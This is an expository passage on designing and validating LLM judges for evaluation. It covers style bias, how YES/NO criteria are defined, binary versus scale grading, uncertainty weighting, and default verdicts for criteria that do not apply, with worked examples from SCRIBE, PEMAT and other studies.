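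Less halo doesn't always mean more accurate grades, though, because a judge that scored at random would have none. Separate grades may also be harder to get right. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), judges agreed with people more on one overall score than on scores for individual traits. A few keywords generally worked better than long rubric descriptions for scoring traits, but the longer descriptions often improved the overall score.

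### The same content in a different style

To show that style caused a higher grade, researchers have to change the style and leave the content alone, because a correlation can't establish the cause. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Claude Opus 5 wrote confident and cautious versions of each paper, and versions with the vocabulary and phrasing typical of native and non-native English writers. All versions were grammatical. Six judges then reviewed them, scoring soundness, significance, evidence, clarity and the paper overall.

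The judges handled the difference between native and non-native writing well. Four of the six gave the native versions somewhat higher clarity scores, but the overall ratings and the scores for soundness, significance and evidence hardly changed.

All six judges gave the confident versions higher scores for soundness, significance and evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confident version higher overall for 40% of the papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. It would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious one. Of the three judges whose scores were compared with those of human reviewers, it was also the closest, so a judge can agree well with people and still be easily swayed by tone.

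The judges seem to have lowered scores for caution more than they raised them for confidence. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges such as "appears to" to the confident versions of the papers, all three judges in the test gave lower overall scores. Removing emphatic words such as "clearly" made a significant difference for only one judge. Compared with the original papers, the cautious versions scored lower with every judge, while the confident versions scored higher with only two.

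Hedging may not be purely a matter of style. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, nine times as many as the originals. "The method should plausibly work" makes a weaker claim than "the method works", and a reviewer might reasonably wonder why the writer is so unsure. Human reviewers had reviewed only the original papers, so the experiment can't show whether they would also have marked down the cautious versions.

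Soumik included a human comparison in a test of formatting. Judges chose between two responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold text. The bias score is the share of choices for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so 0 means no preference. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Readers may like markdown a little, but much less than most of these judges did.

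Soumik traces the study of style bias back to work by Wu and Aji, first released in 2023. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) presented the same scientific ideas in different styles and also found that style influenced the judges' grades. Its remedy is a separate module that identifies a text's style and gives the judge guidance on avoiding bias from it.

These experiments don't yet settle whether a separate correctness prompt keeps style from affecting the correctness score. Macharla Vasu and colleagues collected all the scores in one call, and Soumik's judges chose the better response overall. Hu and colleagues did use one criterion per prompt, but with much older models. Judges do follow instructions to give style more weight. GPT-5.5 preferred the native version 1.2 times as often as the non-native one, and this rose to 6.8 times when Macharla Vasu and colleagues told it to put substantial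 weight on linguistic style. An instruction to ignore style may be harder to follow.

### Telling real overlap from leakage

Defenders of LLM judges can reply that some of the overlap is real, because bad writing can make a claim wrong or unusable. For example, "Students who skip the videos often fail the quiz" could mean that students who often skip the videos fail, or that students who skip them fail often. If the data support only one of these readings, the correctness judge is justified in flagging the wording.

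Research on human raters suggests that correlations between grades can't show how much of the overlap is real. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated videotapes in which the real correlation between the qualities varied widely, but only extreme differences in it reliably affected the correlation between their ratings. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) argues that researchers had not managed to separate real overlap from rater error, and proposes that applied studies stop using halo measures as outcomes.

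An evaluator can edit responses to test whether correctness and style really overlap or the judge is letting style affect its correctness verdicts. Chen and colleagues' test similarly checks whether a judge responds to the right changes. The evaluator prepares four versions of each response: correct and well written, correct and badly written, wrong and well written, and wrong and badly written. Experts with access to the reference material then grade each version's correctness, with no expert seeing two versions of the same response. If their verdict changes when only the writing does, the new wording has probably altered the meaning, and the overlap is real. The evaluator sets those pairs aside and runs the correctness prompt on the rest. If the judge's verdicts still favour the well-written versions, style is affecting them.

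Suppose 100 pairs remain, and the judge gives the two versions different verdicts in 14 of them. In 12 of those pairs, only the well-written version passes, and in the other two, only the badly written one does. If style had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time. Style has therefore raised the pass rate by about 10 percentage points. Random variation between runs would add to the 14 disagreements, but it should favor each version about equally often.

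The evaluator should report the result separately for correct and wrong responses, because a judge that passes polished but false answers misses the errors readers are least likely to catch, whereas failing a few clumsy but correct ones wastes some good material. The evaluator can also use the same four versions to check whether false claims get lower grades under the style prompt, which was the larger of the two effects in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

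## Defining YES and NO

Even a judge that ignores style can give unreliable correctness verdicts if nobody has specified how correct a response has to be. Most responses are partly right, so the definition of YES has to set a threshold. Some judge prompts leave that threshold entirely to the criterion. The judge in *Rubricon* gets the response, one criterion, and an instruction to output YES if the response satisfies the criterion and NO otherwise.

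### What the definition has to settle

The correctness prompt in *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, is more detailed but has no rule for a common case, the incomplete answer. The judge compares an answer with a reference answer and decides whether it is correct, based on factual correctness, completeness and relevance. If the reference lists three files that an agent edited and the answer names only two, the answer is accurate and relevant but incomplete. The judge may output only "yes" or "no", so its verdict doesn't show how it treated the missing file. Adding a rule such as "Answer no if the answer leaves out anything in the reference" would settle how to grade these answers.

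The rubric also needs a rule for missing information. If a criterion is "States the student's score on the week 5 quiz" and the assistant has no access to that score, an honest answer fails and an invented number passes. *Rubricon* instructs criterion writers to drop such a criterion or reword it so that the right behaviour passes, for example "States the score, or explains that the data doesn't include it."

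Examples help most when they are close to the boundary between YES and NO. In SCRIBE's actionability prompt, "engage more" is a NO and "focus on topics like DFT and DTFT" (both from signal processing) is a YES. Both are short instructions to study, but only the second gives the student something specific to work on.

hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* recommends getting such examples from one expert, who marks real outputs as pass or fail and writes a critique of each. The expert starts with about 30 and continues until no new kinds of failure turn up. In one of the guide's own examples, an assistant cancels a flight without first asking for confirmation, and passes. In another, an assistant asks for a customer's name and account number without a secure identity check, and fails. Both critiques describe the fault as a "critical oversight", so a judge that learned from these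 examples would still need a rule for which oversights are bad enough to fail.

### SCRIBE's two definitions of correctness

Fawzi and colleagues wrote a definition of correctness for their human graders, then expanded it for GPT-4.1. The longer version also differs from the original in several places.

| Case | Human graders' rubric | Judge's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption that goes beyond the data | NO | YES if it is logical and harmless |
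| Wrong tool argument, but a correct answer | YES | NO |
| Not enough data to answer | Admitting this and giving sound general advice is fine | No admission required |
| Hedged wording, such as "likely to help" | No rule | Acceptable |

Suppose a student asks, "What should I review before week 6?" The assistant first searches the textbook for "week 6", although that tool needs a topic name, and finds nothing useful. It then calls the prerequisites tool with the right course and week, gets back weeks 3 and 4, and answers, "Review weeks 3 and 4 before you start week 6." A human grader should mark this YES, because the rubric penalises tool misuse only if it makes the answer wrong. The judge should mark it NO, because the second reasoning step in its prompt is to mark NO for any incorrect tool use, and the prompt gives passing a week number to a tool that needs a topic as its example.

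The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. For example, an assistant might answer, "You started the week 4 quiz late, which probably left you less time to go over your mistakes." The tool output confirms the late start but contains nothing about its effect. The verdict is NO under the human rubric, which counts the claimed effect as an assumption beyond the data, but YES under the judge's prompt, which counts it as a harmless, hedged assumption.

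Kappa for correctness was 0.81 on the 60 responses that both humans and GPT-4.1 graded, so either such cases were rare or the humans didn't apply their rubric literally. But the difference still affects what the pass rate means. A model that learned to give more accurate answers while still making untidy tool calls might show little improvement in correctness under the judge's definition. Grading tool arguments as a separate criterion would be cleaner.

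Two steps in the judge's prompt can also conflict. Step 4 allows general advice and harmless assumptions without support from a tool. Step 6 requires the judge to reject unsupported claims, even harmless ones, and gives made-up definitions as an example. If the assistant writes, "Week 5 builds on week 4, so go over week 4 first," without having checked the prerequisites, it is giving harmless study advice but also making an unsupported claim about the course. Two careful graders could therefore cite the prompt for different verdicts.

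Sorting claims by subject would remove most of this conflict. Claims about this student, this course or the meaning of a term would need a source in the tool output or the report, but advice that suits any student would not need one. "Week 5 builds on week 4" would fail without a source, while "Go over last week's material first" would pass without one.

### Small words that change the verdict

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which examines when small decision models can replace LLM judges, includes the yes/no criterion that every factual claim, calculation and reasoning step in the response is correct. This is very strict for long responses. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, a response with twenty claims passes only 67% of the time. An evaluator may want that strictness for drug doses. For a chatty study assistant, "contains no error that would change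 what the student does" is probably closer to what the evaluator intends.

The simplest rule for a criterion containing "and" is that the response must meet every part to get a YES, and the judge's prompt should include that rule. *Rubricon*'s guide to writing criteria recommends splitting most of these criteria instead. "Includes the Greek alphabet and states that it has 24 letters" becomes two criteria, so a response that meets only one can still get credit for it. A longitude and a latitude stay in one criterion because neither is much use alone.

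Lists of examples are also ambiguous. One *Rubricon* rubric, for a question about a friend who can't breathe properly after eating peanuts, requires "at least one appropriate positioning instruction" and gives several examples after "such as". Without the words "at least one", a literal-minded judge could fail a response for leaving out some of the examples. It is safer to add a general rule to the prompt that examples after "such as" are illustrations and that a suitable alternative also counts.

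The criterion may also have to contain the answer. *Rubricon*'s judge doesn't receive the user's question, so a criterion about a film's male lead should name Timothée Chalamet rather than say "Mentions the male lead actor". But even detailed criteria don't always convey what their writers meant. When people without specialist knowledge re-graded 367 expert-written criteria, they agreed with the experts on only 64% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.28.

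Criteria about something that should be absent cause the most trouble. The judge in *Agents of Diffusion* (2026) answers seven yes/no questions about a generated text. For the first six, such as whether the text is fluent and whether it does what the task required, YES is the good answer. The seventh asks whether the text contains unsafe, biased or inappropriate language, so YES is bad. A program that counted the YESes would give seven out of seven to an offensive text that passed the first six, and only six to the same text without the offensive language. The program has to reverse the seventh answer, or the evaluator has to reword the question.

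Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that any negative criterion can be reworded as a positive one. Rewording a criterion as "Does not contain unsafe language" makes YES the good answer, but an empty response still passes.

*Rubricon* removes many such criteria for this reason. For example, "Does not fabricate data" should become a requirement to use the specific values in the user's prompt for the calculation. *Rubricon* keeps necessary safety prohibitions and criteria aimed at a common mistake, such as confusing two similar terms. In the peanut example, pruning removed several "Does not" criteria, and the rubric's correlation with a physician's rubric rose from 0.42 to 0.93, but this is a single question chosen as an illustration. The first round of pruning produced small gains on three of four benchmarks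 and a small loss on the other. That round also removed criteria that weaker models passed more often than stronger ones, so the case against negative criteria rests more on logic than on these results.

### Looking for counterexamples

*Rubricon* includes a self-check written for language models that works just as well for people. Before accepting a criterion, the writer tries to think of a plausible wrong response that would pass and a plausible right response that would fail. If either exists, the writer drops the criterion, rewords it or gives it less weight.

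Under SCRIBE's correctness prompt, the answer about reviewing weeks 3 and 4 gets a NO even though it is right, and a wrong answer could get a YES. Suppose the exam covers the whole course, but the assistant has no information about it and answers, "The exam is likely to focus on the first four weeks." The prompt rejects unknown information only when the assistant presents it as certain, so the word "likely" could be enough for a YES.

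The self-check has not been tested on its own, but *Rubricon* tests a more elaborate version. One model writes the weakest plausible response that still meets every criterion. A second model, which doesn't see the rubric, lists the response's faults, and a third turns those faults into new criteria. This process brought the rubric's ranking of responses closer to the ranking from expert-written rubrics on all four benchmarks. The correlation rose most on a set of professional tasks, from 0.417 to 0.471.

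Careless criteria can make a judge less accurate than no criteria at all. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better of two responses on JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively right. It was accurate 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics that a model had written from the question alone. When the model could read sample responses before writing the rubrics, accuracy rose to 66.8%. Evaluators who write their own definitions should probably read a batch of real responses first.

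### Two answers or a scale

hamel.dev's argument against scales is that nobody knows what to do with a 3 or a 4. A pass or fail forces the expert to decide what matters, and the written critique records that a response passed but could have been better. This advice comes from work with more than 30 companies and not from a controlled comparison, but there is a good practical reason behind it. A six-level scale has five boundaries to define, each of which needs its own examples, while a YES/NO criterion has one.

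Errors are also easier to count. A YES/NO judge can make only two kinds of mistake, passing a bad response or failing a good one, and each has an obvious consequence. If a judge on a numeric scale gives a 3 where the expert gave a 4, it may have missed something, or it may just use the scale more strictly.

The numbers on a scale can also affect the grade directly. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, gave seven judges the same level descriptions with the numbers reversed, so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5. They then converted the reversed scores back and counted how often the two scores matched. Since judges don't always repeat their own scores, they also ran the original scale twice and took the difference:

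$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

Here $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the agreement between two runs with the original scale, and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the agreement between the original and the reversed scale. The table gives results for four of the judges on SummEval, the set of news summaries.

| Judge | Same scale twice | Original and reversed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
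| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

Gemma gave almost the same scores on repeated runs but changed about a fifth of them when the numbers were reversed. The difference exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks. The difference was usually smaller when judges could check a summary against its source than when they had to assess coherence or relevance. Averaging the scores from both directions slightly improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but it takes twice as many calls.

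YES/NO verdicts could have a similar problem, because "yes" isn't a neutral label either, but Kim and colleagues didn't test them. An evaluator can check by asking "Is every claim supported?" in one run and "Is any claim unsupported?" in another. If the judge gives the same answer to both questions, its verdicts contradict each other.

The main argument for scales is that they preserve degrees of quality. Some of the evidence comes from *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. Seven judges graded the same material with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. A statistical model then estimated the underlying quality $\theta$ of each response from the grades. Reliability is the share of the variation in these estimates that reflects real differences between responses and not uncertainty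 about each one:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat\theta)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

The conventional minimum for reliability is 0.7. For replies in a set of conversations, the yes/no criterion "understandability" reached only 0.34 to 0.53, the lowest of any criterion. Three other criteria had three-point scales, and moving them to five points raised their reliability to at least 0.90 with every judge. Moving to seven points brought no consistent improvement.

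Simple arithmetic predicts much of YES/NO's apparent weakness here. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and a perfect grader sorts the responses into groups of equal size. The middle column below shows the share of the variation in quality that the groups capture.

| Levels | Perfect grader, one verdict | Reliability in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.34–0.53 and 0.70–0.73 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.57–0.87 |
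| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90–0.95 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.81–0.97 |

The study's figures can be higher than the perfect grader's because they combine four versions of the prompt. If 90% of responses pass, the perfect grader's figure drops from 0.64 to 0.34, so the low figure for understandability may only mean that nearly every response was understandable. It is a good reason not to rank responses by a single YES or NO, but it isn't evidence that the verdicts were wrong. The study didn't try the two yes/no criteria on a longer scale.

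BinEval, a method from the paper *Ask, Don't Judge* by Cho and colleagues, gets degrees out of YES/NO by asking several questions about each criterion. The score is the share of questions that get a YES:

$$S_d = \frac{1}{|Q_d|}\sum_{q_i \in Q_d} f(q_i)$$

where $Q_d$ is the set of questions for criterion $d$, and $f$ is 1 for YES and 0 for NO. According to NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a summary of the paper, BinEval with a Claude model as judge had an average correlation of 0.563 with the human ratings on SummEval. That is higher than the 0.514 that G-Eval reached with GPT-4 in 2023, although part of the gain may come from the newer judge. UniEval, which asks one yes/no question per criterion, had almost no correlation with people on fluency.

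BinEval was strongest on factual consistency, which breaks down naturally into separate checks. G-Eval remained better on relevance, and revising the questions didn't help there. NotesByLex suggests that relevance is too broad to split into independent questions. Scoring by the share of YESes also weights every question equally unless the evaluator sets different weights.

### Keeping doubt in a binary verdict

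A single YES or NO doesn't show how far a response is from passing. Suppose the criterion is that an answer contains no unsupported claims, and a developer reduces the number in every answer from six to one. The pass rate is still zero. Removing the last claim raises it to 100%, though most of the improvement came earlier. Also counting the unsupported claims would show that progress.

A YES or NO also doesn't show how sure the judge was. The simplest remedy is to allow a third answer, "unsure", and have a person decide those cases. *SESSE* (2026) splits a comparison of two responses into many small questions, answered A, B or NA, and records how many votes each answer gets. The counts show where the judge is unsure, but the method takes about 282 calls per comparison. With capable judges, it was no more accurate than one ordinary prompt that asks for reasoning.

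In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure doubt by asking the judge the same question in six wordings. Six YESes indicate a firm verdict, and four a doubtful one. To turn this into a weight, they take about 2,000 verdicts with known correct answers and calculate the distance between each verdict's share of YESes and the correct answer (1 for YES, 0 for NO). The weight of a new verdict is roughly the share of these known cases with a distance at least as large as its own.

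For example, a verdict with four YESes out of six falls a third short of a full YES. If 300 of 2,000 known cases were at least that far off, the verdict's weight is 301/2,001, or about 0.15. A unanimous verdict has a weight of 1. This procedure, called conformal calibration, limits how often a correct verdict gets a low weight. As long as the new cases resemble the known ones, at most 10% of verdicts are both correct and weighted at 0.1 or less.

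In all 15 combinations of three current judges and five sets of response pairs, this weighting agreed with people's preferences more often than equal weights did, by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from breaking ties, which count as half right and are common when every criterion has the same weight. Taking the majority answer across the six wordings without the weights helped much less.

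Giving a verdict a low weight doesn't always stop it from deciding a close comparison. Pan and colleagues give the example of a nervous job applicant who gets one warm answer and one curt answer. The judge wrongly prefers the curt one on empathy, so the curt answer is credited with four of the five criteria and the warm one with three. If the empathy verdict has a weight of 0.15 and the other four are firm, with a weight of 1 each, the curt answer still wins by 76% to 72%. Any weight above zero can decide a comparison that is otherwise tied, so it is better to report such a pair as too close to call.

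The method also can't detect a judge that is wrong in all six wordings, or distinguish the judge's uncertainty from vagueness in the criterion. Vague or misguided criteria reduce accuracy far more than equal weights do. On one of the five sets, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the preferred response 79.1% of the time with criteria that people had checked, and 53.8% with criteria that a model had generated. Weighting the verdicts on the generated criteria raised the lower figure only to 55.1%.

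## Default answers when a criterion does not apply

Even a well-defined criterion doesn't apply to every response. If a student asks when the exam is and the assistant answers "On 12 June", the answer is fine but contains no advice. A judge grading actionability still has to return a verdict. Without a rule for such cases, one judge may fail the answer for offering no steps, and another may pass it because the student didn't need any.

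An evaluator can prevent this with a default rule that sets the verdict in advance for a class of cases. SCRIBE's prompt, for example, gives every informational question a YES on actionability. Whether that is sensible depends on the definition of actionability, which varies a lot.

### What counts as actionable

The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), is an established instrument for measuring actionability. According to AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?*, material is actionable when readers with different backgrounds and levels of health literacy can tell from it what they can do. Like SCRIBE's actionability prompt, PEMAT doesn't check whether the advice is accurate.

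Raters score a printed leaflet on seven actionability items, such as whether it addresses the reader directly and whether it breaks actions into manageable steps. Only two items, on calculations and on charts or tables, have a "not applicable" option. The most basic item, whether the leaflet names at least one action, has no such option. Under AHRQ's *Item 20*, telling parents to make sure their children wear bicycle helmets meets this requirement, but a statistic about cyclists who died without helmets does not.

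So a purely factual leaflet fails, while a purely factual answer from SCRIBE's assistant may pass. Both rules are reasonable because a health leaflet is usually supposed to get patients to do something, whereas a student who asks for the exam date only wants the date.

*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024) adapted the patient-education definition to automated decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. An explanation is actionable if people can use it to identify steps that would change the decision. Half of the test scenarios had a favourable outcome, such as an approved loan. The definition fits these awkwardly because the applicant has no reason to change anything.

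Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2025), in *FinGrAct*, call a fact-checking explanation of a false claim actionable if it identifies the errors, corrects them and links to supporting sources, even if the reader doesn't have to do anything. Their scores for identifying and correcting errors are shares of the false statements in the claim, so a completely true claim would have no score for either. They avoid this problem by grading only explanations of claims that are at least partly false.

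Song, Anik and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamic Fusion Model for Consistent Crisis Response*, had GPT-4o mini grade replies to people who asked for help on Twitter during hurricanes. A reply gets 0 if it offers no practical guidance, 1 if the guidance is incomplete or too general, and 2 if the person can follow it immediately. There is no "not applicable" option. A kind reply to someone who mainly wanted emotional support would get 0 if it contained no practical guidance. "I don't know" would also get 0, although some of the prompts for writing the replies tell the model to say that when it has no answer.

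In tutoring, "actionable" means almost the reverse of what it usually does. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from EPFL, counts a tutor's message as actionable if its ending leaves the student with real thinking to do. "How much do the cold cuts cost?" passes in a maths problem because the student has to calculate something. "Does that make sense?" fails, as does a message in which the tutor works out the sum and moves on. Giving the answer fails even if the student asked for it.

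Their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes missed this. In one chemistry conversation, the tutor asked why a fluid is called "supercritical" and gave the reason in the next sentence. The human annotators marked the message as not actionable, but the judge passed it, apparently because it contained a question.

These definitions differ so much that a pass rate on "actionability" means little without the prompt. A crisis reply that tells someone exactly what to do would get full marks under Song and colleagues' definition, while a tutor who did the same with a maths problem would fail.

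### SCRIBE's actionability prompt

The actionability prompt adds five steps to the general template:

1. Decide whether the question calls for action or is purely informational. If it is informational, mark YES.
2. If it calls for action, check whether the response gives clear, focused steps that the student can apply. They can be fairly high-level.
3. If the tools returned too little for detailed steps, check whether the response still offers practical next steps based on what was available.
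4. Mark NO if the response offers only broad encouragement or uses technical terms without explaining them.
5. Mark YES if, overall, the student can tell what to do next, even in general terms. Ignore tool relevance, usefulness and correctness.

The judge should give a YES "automatically without reviewing the response" when the question is informational, such as one about course structure, exercises, resources, definitions or explanations. But the template makes the judge summarise the response before this step, so it can't really follow that instruction. The prompt would be cleaner if the judge classified the question first and stopped there if it was informational.

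The examples of vague advice are "study more", "improve your skills" and "engage better", none of which gives the student anything specific to work on. "Improve competency_anticipation" names a particular behaviour, but it also fails because it uses the software's label, which a student is unlikely to understand.

Step 3 covers answers that couldn't have been more specific. If a student asks which problems to practise and the assistant has no access to the problem sets, it can still pass by naming the topics to review. This is fair when the information doesn't exist, but the tools may also have returned too little because the assistant called the wrong one. The actionability judge must ignore the choice of tool, so it may excuse a limitation that the assistant caused. That error should show up in the tool relevance verdict.

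Fawzi and colleagues gave their human graders a similar allowance, but fallback advice counted only if the assistant hadn't made it up. The judge's version omits this condition because correctness has its own prompt. Clear but invented advice should therefore get a NO from the human graders and a YES from the judge.

The default also gives an automatic YES when a student requests extra exercises or resources, which is odd because a student who asks for exercises wants something to do. An assistant that provides three exercises and one that apologises and provides none would both pass. The relevance prompt may not separate them either, since an on-topic attempt is enough when information is missing.

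### When a criterion doesn't apply and when the judge can't tell

"Does not apply" and "cannot tell" are easy to confuse because in both cases the judge has no good reason to choose YES or NO. They differ in whether more evidence would help. The answer "On 12 June" contains no advice, so more information about the course would not help the judge decide whether the advice is good. But if an assistant says that a student started the week 5 quiz late, and the judge's copy of the tool output is cut off before week 5, the missing lines would show whether the claim is supported.

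When a criterion doesn't apply, an evaluator has three main options: a default YES, a default NO, or a "not applicable" verdict that drops the response from the count. A fourth option, "cannot assess", is for missing evidence.

A default NO makes sense when every response ought to meet the criterion, as with health leaflets. When a good response doesn't need to meet it, a default NO penalizes that response unfairly. Zhao and colleagues have no "not applicable" option for actionability, so a tutor's closing message fails even though it correctly confirms that the student got the right answer. If a conversation has three tutor messages and the last is a confirmation, at most two thirds can pass, while a conversation that never reaches the answer can still get 100%.

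Zhao and colleagues do leave cases out when scoring whether the tutor recognised the student's mistake and how gently the tutor corrected it. The judge first decides whether the student's previous message contains a mistake. If it doesn't, the judge records −1 for both criteria, and neither rate includes that message.

Leaving out an item that doesn't apply can change a score considerably. Suppose a leaflet has no calculations or charts and meets four of the other five PEMAT actionability items. AHRQ tells raters to divide only by the items that apply, so the leaflet scores 4 out of 5, or 80%. It would score 57% if the two items that don't apply counted as failures, and 86% if they counted as passes.

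A study's calculation may differ from AHRQ's, so it is worth checking. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Generative AI for the Creation of Patient Education*, which applied a Chinese version of the tool, excludes "not applicable" items from the final score but gives a formula that divides by the "total number of items". If that total includes the "not applicable" items, the leaflet above would fall short of the study's threshold of 70 for good actionability, although it scores well above it under AHRQ's rule.

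Amazon's cloud service Bedrock uses different treatments for different criteria. AWS's *Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, a documentation page, lists the prompts for when that model is the judge:

- **Following instructions:** the judge answers "Not applicable" if the user gave no explicit instructions, and Bedrock ignores these cases.
- **Logical coherence:** a response that only presents facts and doesn't need an argument gets the highest grade by default.
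- **Completeness:** a response that says there isn't enough information counts as complete if that is true.

The instruction-following prompt also gives a "Yes" to a purely evasive response. Suppose a model evades 20% of requests that contain instructions and follows the instructions in 70% of the rest. Its pass rate is 76%. If it evaded half of the requests and still followed the instructions in 70% of the rest, its pass rate would rise to 85%. The instruction-following score alone would therefore reward evasion, although AWS has a separate refusal check that would catch many of these responses.

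SCRIBE's default doesn't have this flaw because it depends on the student's question rather than the assistant's response, so an assistant can't earn more automatic passes by giving worse answers. Basing defaults on the question is a good rule in general.

Autorubric has a verdict for missing evidence, CANNOT_ASSESS. Rao and Callison-Burch let the evaluator choose in advance how this verdict affects the score. SKIP removes the criterion from the score, while ZERO, PARTIAL and FAIL keep it and give it a value that depends on the option. They used SKIP in their own benchmark tests. If SKIP removes every criterion, the response scores 0, the same as a response that failed them all. An evaluator should remove those cases before averaging.

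The standard yes/no verdicts in those tests were MET, UNMET and CANNOT_ASSESS, with no separate verdict for a criterion that doesn't apply. A judge might reasonably use CANNOT_ASSESS both for criteria that don't apply and for criteria it can't assess, and the evaluator would then have to read the judge's explanations to tell the two cases apart.

Dropping the "cannot tell" cases can also bias the result, because those responses may be worse than the rest. Suppose a judge gives 150 YESes and 30 NOs and can't assess 20 responses. The pass rate is 83% without those 20, 75% if they would all have failed, and 85% if they would all have passed. Reporting that range, or having a person look at the 20, is more honest than reporting only 83%.

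### What a default YES does to the pass rate

Let $d$ be the share of informational questions and $p$ the pass rate on the questions that call for action. With a default YES, the overall pass rate $P$ is

$$P = d + (1-d)\,p$$

All the informational questions pass, so only the second term depends on how good the assistant's advice is. If $d$ is known, the evaluator can recover the more useful figure:

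$$p = \frac{P-d}{1-d}$$

On actionability, the fine-tuned ToolACE-8B passed 84.9% of the time and the original model 70.8%, a gap of 14 points. Fawzi and colleagues don't report $d$. They balanced the 192 test questions across four categories: where to improve, how to improve, what to do next time, and how the course works. If the categories are equal in size and only the last is informational, $d$ is 25%. But the prompt also treats requests for explanations as informational, and the paper's example of a "where to improve" question is "Why did my performance drop?" If all "where to improve" questions also passed automatically, $d$ would be 50%.

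| Assumed share of informational questions | Fine-tuned | Original | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 70.8% | 14.1 |
| 25% | 79.9% | 61.1% | 18.8 |
| 50% | 69.8% | 41.7% | 28.1 |

At 25%, the real difference in advice quality is about 19 points. At 50%, the original model gives usable advice less than half the time, even though its pass rate is 71%.

A default NO shrinks the gap by the same amount. With $d$ at 25%, the two models would pass 59.9% and 45.8% of the time, again 14 points apart. Either default gives both models the same verdict on a quarter of the questions, so choosing YES or NO changes both scores but not the gap between them. Excluding the informational questions restores the full gap.

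Counting the NOs helps here because a default YES never adds to the count. The original model got 56 NOs and the fine-tuned model got 29, so fine-tuning cut the failures roughly in half, whatever the value of $d$.

### Sorting errors and different mixes of questions

All of this assumes that the judge sorts the questions correctly. SCRIBE's prompt for writing test questions includes the example "Should I rewatch Week 5 videos?" The question is about course content, which suggests an automatic YES, but the student is asking what to do. A question such as "How is the final grade calculated, and how can I raise mine?" asks for both information and advice. The judge's prompt has no rule for such mixed questions. A sensible rule would be to treat any question that asks for advice as actionable.

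When the judge misclassifies a question that calls for action as informational, a bad answer passes by default. Suppose $d$ is 25% and the judge makes this mistake on a tenth of the questions that call for action. The original model's pass rate rises by 2.9 points and the fine-tuned model's by 1.5, because the original model is weaker and has more failures that the default turns into passes. The gap between them shrinks again, to under 13 points. If the judge instead misclassifies an informational question as one that calls for action, it fails good factual answers for lacking steps.

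GPT-4.1 and the human graders agreed perfectly on actionability in SCRIBE's check, so there is no sign that such errors were common. But they could easily appear with a different judge or more ambiguous questions.

The judge also classifies the question again for every response, after summarising that response. A response without advice could therefore lead the judge to label the question informational and excuse the missing advice it should penalise. It is safer to classify each question once, without showing the judge a response, and use that label for every assistant.

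The people who check the judge need the same sorting rule as the judge. In the tutoring benchmark, the annotators' rubric treats a student who expresses uncertainty without committing to an answer as having made a mistake, but the judge's prompt says that a student who is only expressing uncertainty has not made one. Zhao and colleagues calculate two of their rates only from messages that follow a mistake, so this small difference changes which messages count toward those rates.

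Even when every question is sorted correctly, pass rates from different test sets can be misleading. Suppose assistant A gives good advice on 70% of the questions that need it, and assistant B on 80%. Informational questions pass by default. If they make up half of A's test set but only a tenth of B's, A passes 85% of the time and B 82%, even though B gives good advice more often when it is needed.

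The same thing can happen to one assistant over time. Students probably ask more about grading and exam dates near the end of a course, so the pass rate would go up even if the advice stayed the same. A developer who had just changed the prompt might think the change caused the increase.

Comparing models on the same questions is safer, because a default can narrow the gap between them but can't reverse it. For example, a different share of informational questions might make the fine-tuned 8B models' lead over Llama 70B on familiar courses look smaller.

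### Choosing between a default YES and leaving cases out

The best argument for a default YES is that it doesn't penalize an assistant for rightly giving no advice. With a default NO, the easiest way to improve the score would be to end every factual answer with advice such as "Review your notes before the exam," which would make answers longer without helping students more.

A default answer also gives every response a verdict, which is convenient when a program needs one. SCRIBE's training examples needed a YES on every criterion, so a default NO would have removed all the informational questions, leaving no examples to train the fine-tuned models to answer them. A "not applicable" verdict could work, but the program would have to keep every example without a NO, rather than only those with a YES on every criterion.

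Leaving cases out is better when the evaluator wants to know how good the advice is, especially if many questions are informational or the mix varies between test sets. This loses little precision, because the excluded responses had passed for every assistant and couldn't help tell the assistants apart. The evaluator should report how many questions are left, because a 90% pass rate on 150 questions is much stronger evidence than 90% on 10.

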